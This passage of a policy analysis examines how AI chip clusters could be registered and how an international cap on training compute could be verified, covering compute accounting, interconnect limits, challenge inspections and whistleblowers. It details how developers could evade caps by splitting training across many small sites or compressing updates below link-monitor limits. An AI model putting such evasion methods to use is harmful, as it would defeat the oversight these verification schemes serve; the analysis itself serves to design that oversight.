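If the three data centres used 5-gigabit links, as some of the sites in Google's four-region run did, the 2024 proposal wouldn't cover them either. The draft treaty would cover them, since each data centre is thousands of times above the treaty's limit.

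Among existing laws, only the EU's covers the small sites, and it depends on the developer to report the run. If the developer replaced the GH200s with H100s, the amended treaty would again cover the sites only as a group.

### Common control and common purpose

A rule could instead add up all the chips that one person or company controls, wherever they are. The same early version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has suitable wording. It defines a company's affiliate as anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or is "under common control" with it, including through intermediaries. If a cluster rule used this definition, a developer couldn't lawfully avoid registration by putting each site in a different subsidiary.

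A higher limit would affect fewer owners. According to earlier counts, smaller or unknown owners hold about 3.36 million AI chips outside China. If these chips are about as fast as H100s, they could make up at most 210,000 holdings of 16 chips, or about 6,700 holdings of 500. A limit of 500 H100-equivalents per owner would still cover the 544 chips at the 34 sites, but not the two sites that could exceed the treaty's cap.

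A rule based on common control would also cover many organisations whose chips aren't training anything together. A retailer might have a small AI server in each of 300 shops, and a university might have chips in dozens of departments. They could comply by sending the regulator a list of sites, which is much less intrusive than an inspection of each one. The rule would not cover independent organisations that train a model together, since nobody controls them all. It would also have to specify whether rented chips count as the owner's or the customer's.

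A rule based on purpose would fit those cases better. It could cover any chips used to train the same model, regardless of who owns them or how they communicate. A group of companies training a model together would then have to register, and the retailer would not. But proving a common purpose takes evidence from software, messages or staff, whereas a regulator can establish ownership from company records and invoices.

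The treaty's phrase "perform workloads together" also covers work other than training. Under this wording, the 280,000 graphics cards that once simulated proteins for Folding@home could count as one covered cluster if inspectors decided that the cards were AI chips. Limiting the phrase to training would exempt such projects, but it would also give owners more reason to describe training as something else.

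A common-control rule, which would make large owners list their chips, could work together with a purpose rule, which would prohibit unreported joint training by anyone. A legislature could also make it an offence to divide hardware to avoid registration, as American law does for splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, but a single internal message saying that every site was limited to exactly 16 chips to avoid registration might be enough.

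### Who else would have to register

MIRI wants its limits to be high enough that individuals never break them by accident. Rahman expects the memory limit to affect few ordinary users because research workstations and servers with eight H100s (640 GB of memory) are well below it. He also exempts film studios' rendering farms because their graphics cards don't use high-bandwidth memory.

The treaty, however, refers to "accelerator memory" of any kind, and its definition of AI chips can include hardware that people have repurposed for AI. Under that wording, 54 gaming cards with 24 GB each would exceed the memory limit if they were in the same building. A large internet café with 81 cards of 16 GB each would also exceed it, even if the cards' combined speed were below the computing limit. Restricting the memory limit to high-bandwidth memory would exempt the café, but a room with enough fast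 gaming cards would still exceed the computing limit.

Newer servers are a more common problem. A single server with eight chips of the type in Nvidia's GB200 rack would have 1,536 GB of memory and the speed of about 18 H100s, which exceeds both limits. Many small companies and university departments will eventually replace their H100 servers with something at least that powerful. Rahman says in one passage that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would have to register, which contradicts his proposed limit of 1,280 GB and makes the burden look smaller than it would be.

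The definition doesn't mention ownership either. If two unrelated tenants each kept ten H100s in the same office building, together their chips would exceed the limit. A workable rule would have to specify whether chips in the same place count together when they have different owners, and which owner must register them.

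## Verifying an international cap on training compute

A domestic regulator can order a company to list its chips and punish it for lying. Governments that agree to cap training compute have no such power over one another, so each needs its own evidence that the others are complying. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warns that writers on AI tend to confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. In one, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody within a country diverts a significant quantity of material from civilian plants to weapons. In the other, states that have signed arms control agreements check whether their rivals are keeping to the agreed limits. A compute cap would combine the two, because each government would have to account for its own chips and convince the others that its accounts were complete.

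### Declared and undeclared chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the verifier's work into two jobs. At declared sites, inspectors know where the chips are but must establish what they have been used for. Inspectors must also rule out undeclared capacity, such as a hidden data centre or "large, decentralized collections of AI chips".

Much of the verification at declared sites is bookkeeping, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting. The operator records what every chip did. Inspectors test the records, for example by rerunning some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to allow a violation.

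How few depends on the cap. At 30% of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 9.4 × 10²¹ operations in a year. The number needed to reach 10²⁴ operations, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, is therefore

10²⁴ ÷ (9.4 × 10²¹) ≈ 107 H100s

A company with a million H100-equivalents would have to account for 99.99% of its chip-hours to rule out a violation of that size. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, accounting for about 99% would be enough.

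### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten split treaty enforcement into three problems: preventing violations on monitored chips, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They then ask how each problem changes as the compute needed for a violation falls.

Monitoring known chips becomes more expensive but still works, because inspectors deal with each chip individually. If cameras, power readings and reruns leave too much doubt, the authorities can cut the building's power. As a last resort for tracking new chips, governments could halt production at the few factories that make them. Authorities have no such fallback when searching for hidden chips, because they can't cut power to a building they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this search fails first as sites shrink and blend in with ordinary buildings,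 leaving inspectors to monitor only the chips that governments choose to show them.

The smallest unhidden site that inspectors could find is estimated at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the owner is hiding the site, inspectors couldn't rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000, by the same estimate. A site with 16 chips is 625 times smaller than the lower figure, so a physical search would be practically useless for finding it.

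Both limits apply to a single building, so they are a poor guide to split runs. Inspectors could find every building above the limit and still miss hundreds of smaller ones that together exceed the cap. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws a similar distinction, treating a secret cluster as a detection problem and a run spread across companies or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution. The best available bound on scattered chips is the rough count of a million chips without a traced owner.

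Koopmanschap and Barten's ranking covers technical feasibility only. They don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after someone found a violation. If a government refused to let foreigners into its chip factories, the second sub-problem could fail before the third.

The limits also become less useful over time. MIRI's draft treaty cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs a site with 10,000 chips today would need one with 16 in about six years. This is one reason the draft would also restrict research.

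### Three designs and what they do about scattered training

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification. Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so a government that distrusted one could rely on the others. They don't rate how well the layers would work against very small sites, so the last column below is our inference from how each layer works.

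| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Could it expose an undeclared 16-chip site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | chips keep secure records of what they ran | unsolved security problems; older chips may need replacing | only if the chips were built to report themselves |
| Network taps | devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | not yet proven secure | no |
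| Sensors | power and other readings show whether reported work adds up | inspectors need trusted computers for the analysis | no |
| Whistleblower programmes | staff report violations confidentially | depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | yes |
| Interviews | inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | some people lie well | yes, if they question the right people |
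| National intelligence | agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | others can't easily check the findings | yes |

The layers that depend on people are also the closest to ready because they need no new technology, while the others need years of development and testing. Baker and colleagues analyze only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Their analysis covers the example of 10,000 chips at 625 addresses, but not Rahman's run of 10²⁵ operations, which needs only 544 chips.

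Scher and Thiergart's catalogue, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommends tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many data centres work on the same run. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of, say, 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites. The warning was sound, but a group of 5,000 chips is more than 300 times as large as the sites in Rahman's simulation.

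MIRI's draft treaty goes furthest. Besides its 10²⁴ FLOP cap and its 16-chip limit, it would require member states to locate the chips that already exist when the agreement takes effect, using a combination of mandatory reporting, sales records, electricity data, police work and intelligence.

MIRI defends the search for old chips against critics who consider it pointless because new production will soon dwarf the existing stock. It argues that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This is right for split runs, because 544 hidden chips can do the same work whether the world has 20 million others or 200 million. MIRI also argues that voluntary declarations would convince nobody, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

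MIRI's draft would also use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find out whether people with the skills for the restricted research are doing it. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have those skills, and a secret training run needs some of the same people. Even 20,000 researchers would be far fewer to check than a million buildings, but a cheating government could decide which researchers the inspectors met.

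### Limiting the links between declared machines

Most chips at declared sites would probably spend their time on inference, which means answering users' requests. An inspector needs to distinguish inference from training without reading a company's code or data. One proposal is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips, because copies of a model in training have to exchange updates, while copies that answer users don't need to communicate with one another.

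*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the bandwidth needed to train and to run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. In conventional training, each copy of the model would send about 10¹¹ bytes a second. A group of 72 chips answering users would need about 10⁶ bytes a second, 100,000 times less.

A project supervised by Aaron Scher, a co-author of the draft treaty, tested the idea on two connected machines with two A100s each. Conventional training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines. Generating text sent an average of about 10 kilobytes a second, and generating images peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. A limit of one megabyte a second therefore separated training from inference, except when a machine was first loading a model.

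The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, synchronising every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each synchronisation still caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which the monitor detected.

That result is encouraging only for the basic form of DiLoCo. Newer methods compress the updates and avoid the bursts. By the earlier traffic estimates, a compressed run with a 160-billion-parameter model would average just under one megabyte a second, which is about the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that further advances could bring training traffic below the limit, and they call for more tests.

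A different objection is that link limits may not constrain reinforcement learning, which resembles answering users and needs fewer updates between chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test this objection. If it holds, link limits might stop a developer from training a new model from scratch but allow large improvements to an existing one.

Under the limits, each group of chips can still train a model by itself. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and very slow ones to everything else. At 30% of rated speed, 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about ten months without sending any data outside the group. Reaching 10²⁶ would take them 83 years. Link limits therefore work much better for a high cap than for MIRI's lower one.

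The prototype also ran as ordinary software on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily falsify the readings. A treaty would need hardware that both sides trusted.

### Eighteen visits among a million buildings

Link limits apply only to declared sites. For undeclared sites, six of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice.

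The usual precedent is New START, a US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 2011 and allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Rahman dates these inspections to 2011–2022, but they stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia formally barred American inspectors in August 2022, which may explain his end date. Inspectors visited only facilities that the two governments had declared, so the treaty provides about nine years of experience with checking known sites but little evidence about how to search for unknown ones.

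Suppose inspectors under a compute treaty also had 18 visits a year and chose at random among a million buildings, 625 of which held part of a secret run. The chance that they would find at least one is

1 − (1 − 625 ÷ 1,000,000)¹⁸ ≈ 1.1%

At 18 visits a year, inspectors would need 89 years, or 1,600 visits, on average to find the first site. For an even chance of finding one within a year, they would need about 1,100 visits. If the run used only 34 sites, the chance of finding one in a year with 18 visits would fall to 0.06%.

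Tips would change these odds far more than extra visits. Nobody knows how accurate tips about secret training would be, so the last two rows of this table are only illustrations:

| How inspectors choose buildings | Chance that one visit finds a site | Chance of finding at least one in 18 visits |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 in 1,600 | 1.1% |
| From tips, of which 1 in 50 is right | 1 in 50 | about 30% |
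| From tips, of which 1 in 10 is right | 1 in 10 | about 85% |

The inspected government might refuse to open the building. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can make refusal itself a violation, and that nuclear inspectors already presume an uncooperative state is hiding something. This rule would be hard to apply if each side demanded visits mainly to look at the other's military computers. A fixed yearly number of visits limits that abuse, but it also means inspectors can't waste many visits on poor tips.

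### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues consider this unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The more cautious view seems right for a treaty, since a government can choose loyal people and punish whistleblowers and their families.

Besides money, an informant who exposes a state's secret run would need a way to contact the inspectors without their own government noticing, and probably asylum for themselves and their family. The member states would have to fund the reward jointly, because a payment from a rival government would look like payment for spying. Such a programme might not attract the engineers at the centre of a run. A technician who services several of the sites would know less, but might be easier to reach and could still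 give inspectors an address.

Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and track suspicious purchases without anyone's permission, as they already do for nuclear programmes. But their findings are harder to use in public, because an agency may not want to reveal how it learned of a site, and the accused government can dismiss an unexplained accusation as a pretext.

Challenge inspections help with this problem because an agency can identify a building to inspect without revealing its informant. The inspectors can then collect evidence that all sides can examine.

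### How much hidden compute could governments accept?

No combination of these methods would find every hidden chip. In the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements. Daley says governments negotiating over AI would likewise have to decide how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly.

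Existing proposals imply very different answers. Koopmanschap and Barten list four that include a cap on training compute. MIRI's is the lowest, at 10²⁴ operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 10²⁵, while *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both set it at 10²⁷. The table compares these caps with Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limits, assuming 30% of rated speed and no loss from splitting:

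| Cap | H100s that could reach it in a year | Could searchers find them in one building? | Number of 16-chip sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 107 | no | 7 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,070 | not by satellite, and not reliably by other means | 67 |
| 10²⁷ | 107,000 | yes, unless the owner is hiding it | about 6,700 |

Only the highest cap matches what a physical search can find. The two proposals with that cap would also require licences for runs above 10²⁵ operations, so verifiers would face the same difficulty at that lower threshold.

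Governments could instead set the legal cap well below the amount of compute that worries them, as a safety margin. If they feared models trained with 10²⁶ operations and banned anything above 10²⁴, a run slightly over the cap would be illegal but not yet dangerous. Inspectors would only need to be confident of finding runs about 100 times the cap. In Rahman's simulation, a run of that size takes 4,706 small sites, so somebody would probably report one of them.

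A small violation of MIRI's cap might be tolerable today. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each took roughly four to five times the capped amount of compute, and anyone can already download them, so a violator who secretly trained a similar model would gain little. This safety margin would shrink as algorithms improved. If they kept improving threefold a year, 10²⁴ operations would achieve in three years what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, so the margin depends heavily on the restrictions on research. MIRI also warns that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

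How quickly inspectors detect a run matters as well as its size. Daley points out that if they discover it after the developer has finished and copied the model, they provide information but are too late to give a warning. These considerations suggest that verifiers should aim to find large violations early and accept that some small ones will succeed. That standard would be defensible for an agreement meant to prevent surprise, but weak if a single undetected model could cause a catastrophe, as MIRI fears.

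Opponents of a nuclear test-ban treaty could always demand more certainty. They argued, for example, that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but how useful it was in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Low-communication training could easily cause the same kind of dispute over an AI treaty. It works in public runs, but nobody has tried it across thousands of sites, so people can use the same evidence to argue either that a treaty is unverifiable or that cheating is impractical.

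More intrusive inspections wouldn't necessarily settle the argument. Records that show whether a data centre trained a forbidden model may also reveal how fast a country can assemble computing power and which sites do military work. Daley expects governments to respond by restricting access, which would make the other side less certain and lead it to ask for still more access. He proposes letting inspected states verify exactly what inspectors collected and kept, but accepts that some secrets would leak anyway.

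### Disclosure proposals and the US–China talks

Two proposals from November 2026 would start with disclosures by AI companies. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for companies to report regularly how much of their compute goes to research, safety work and customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. This would let companies prove that they are slowing down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure in which a company logs each job, sorts the jobs by purpose and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an auditor then verifies them.

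Dean and Larsen estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough for their example, in which research on making models more capable falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. But it is far too coarse for a cap on individual runs, because 6% of a company's million H100-equivalents is 60,000 chips, which could perform about 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year.

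Lifland recognises that auditors would also have to rule out hidden compute, and Dean and Larsen count the use of outside compute among the evasions that worry them most. Disclosure doesn't solve the problem of scattered sites, but it would produce audited inventories of the largest companies' chips. A government would then find it harder to omit those chips from a later treaty declaration.

According to *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026), US and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that in September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November. None of these arrangements caps training or gives anyone a right to inspect.

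Some analysts think arms control is the wrong approach to AI in principle. NIPP, an American security think tank, argues that counting and capping suit weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability and the real competition is over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a serious objection to treating AI models like missiles, but it has less force against a compute cap, which would count chips. Panda considers domestic and international politics the main obstacle to nuclear verification and expects the same for AI.

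*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. This advice especially suits chip records, because a chip that disappears before anyone registers it may never be found. It also suits detection methods, which can take years to test. Before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to verify it. Daley thinks AI can't wait that long and suggests short exercises, which countries could begin separately or unofficially. One useful exercise would be to place a few dozen AI servers in ordinary buildings, connect them for a training run and see whether a team with realistic legal powers could find them and prove they were working together.
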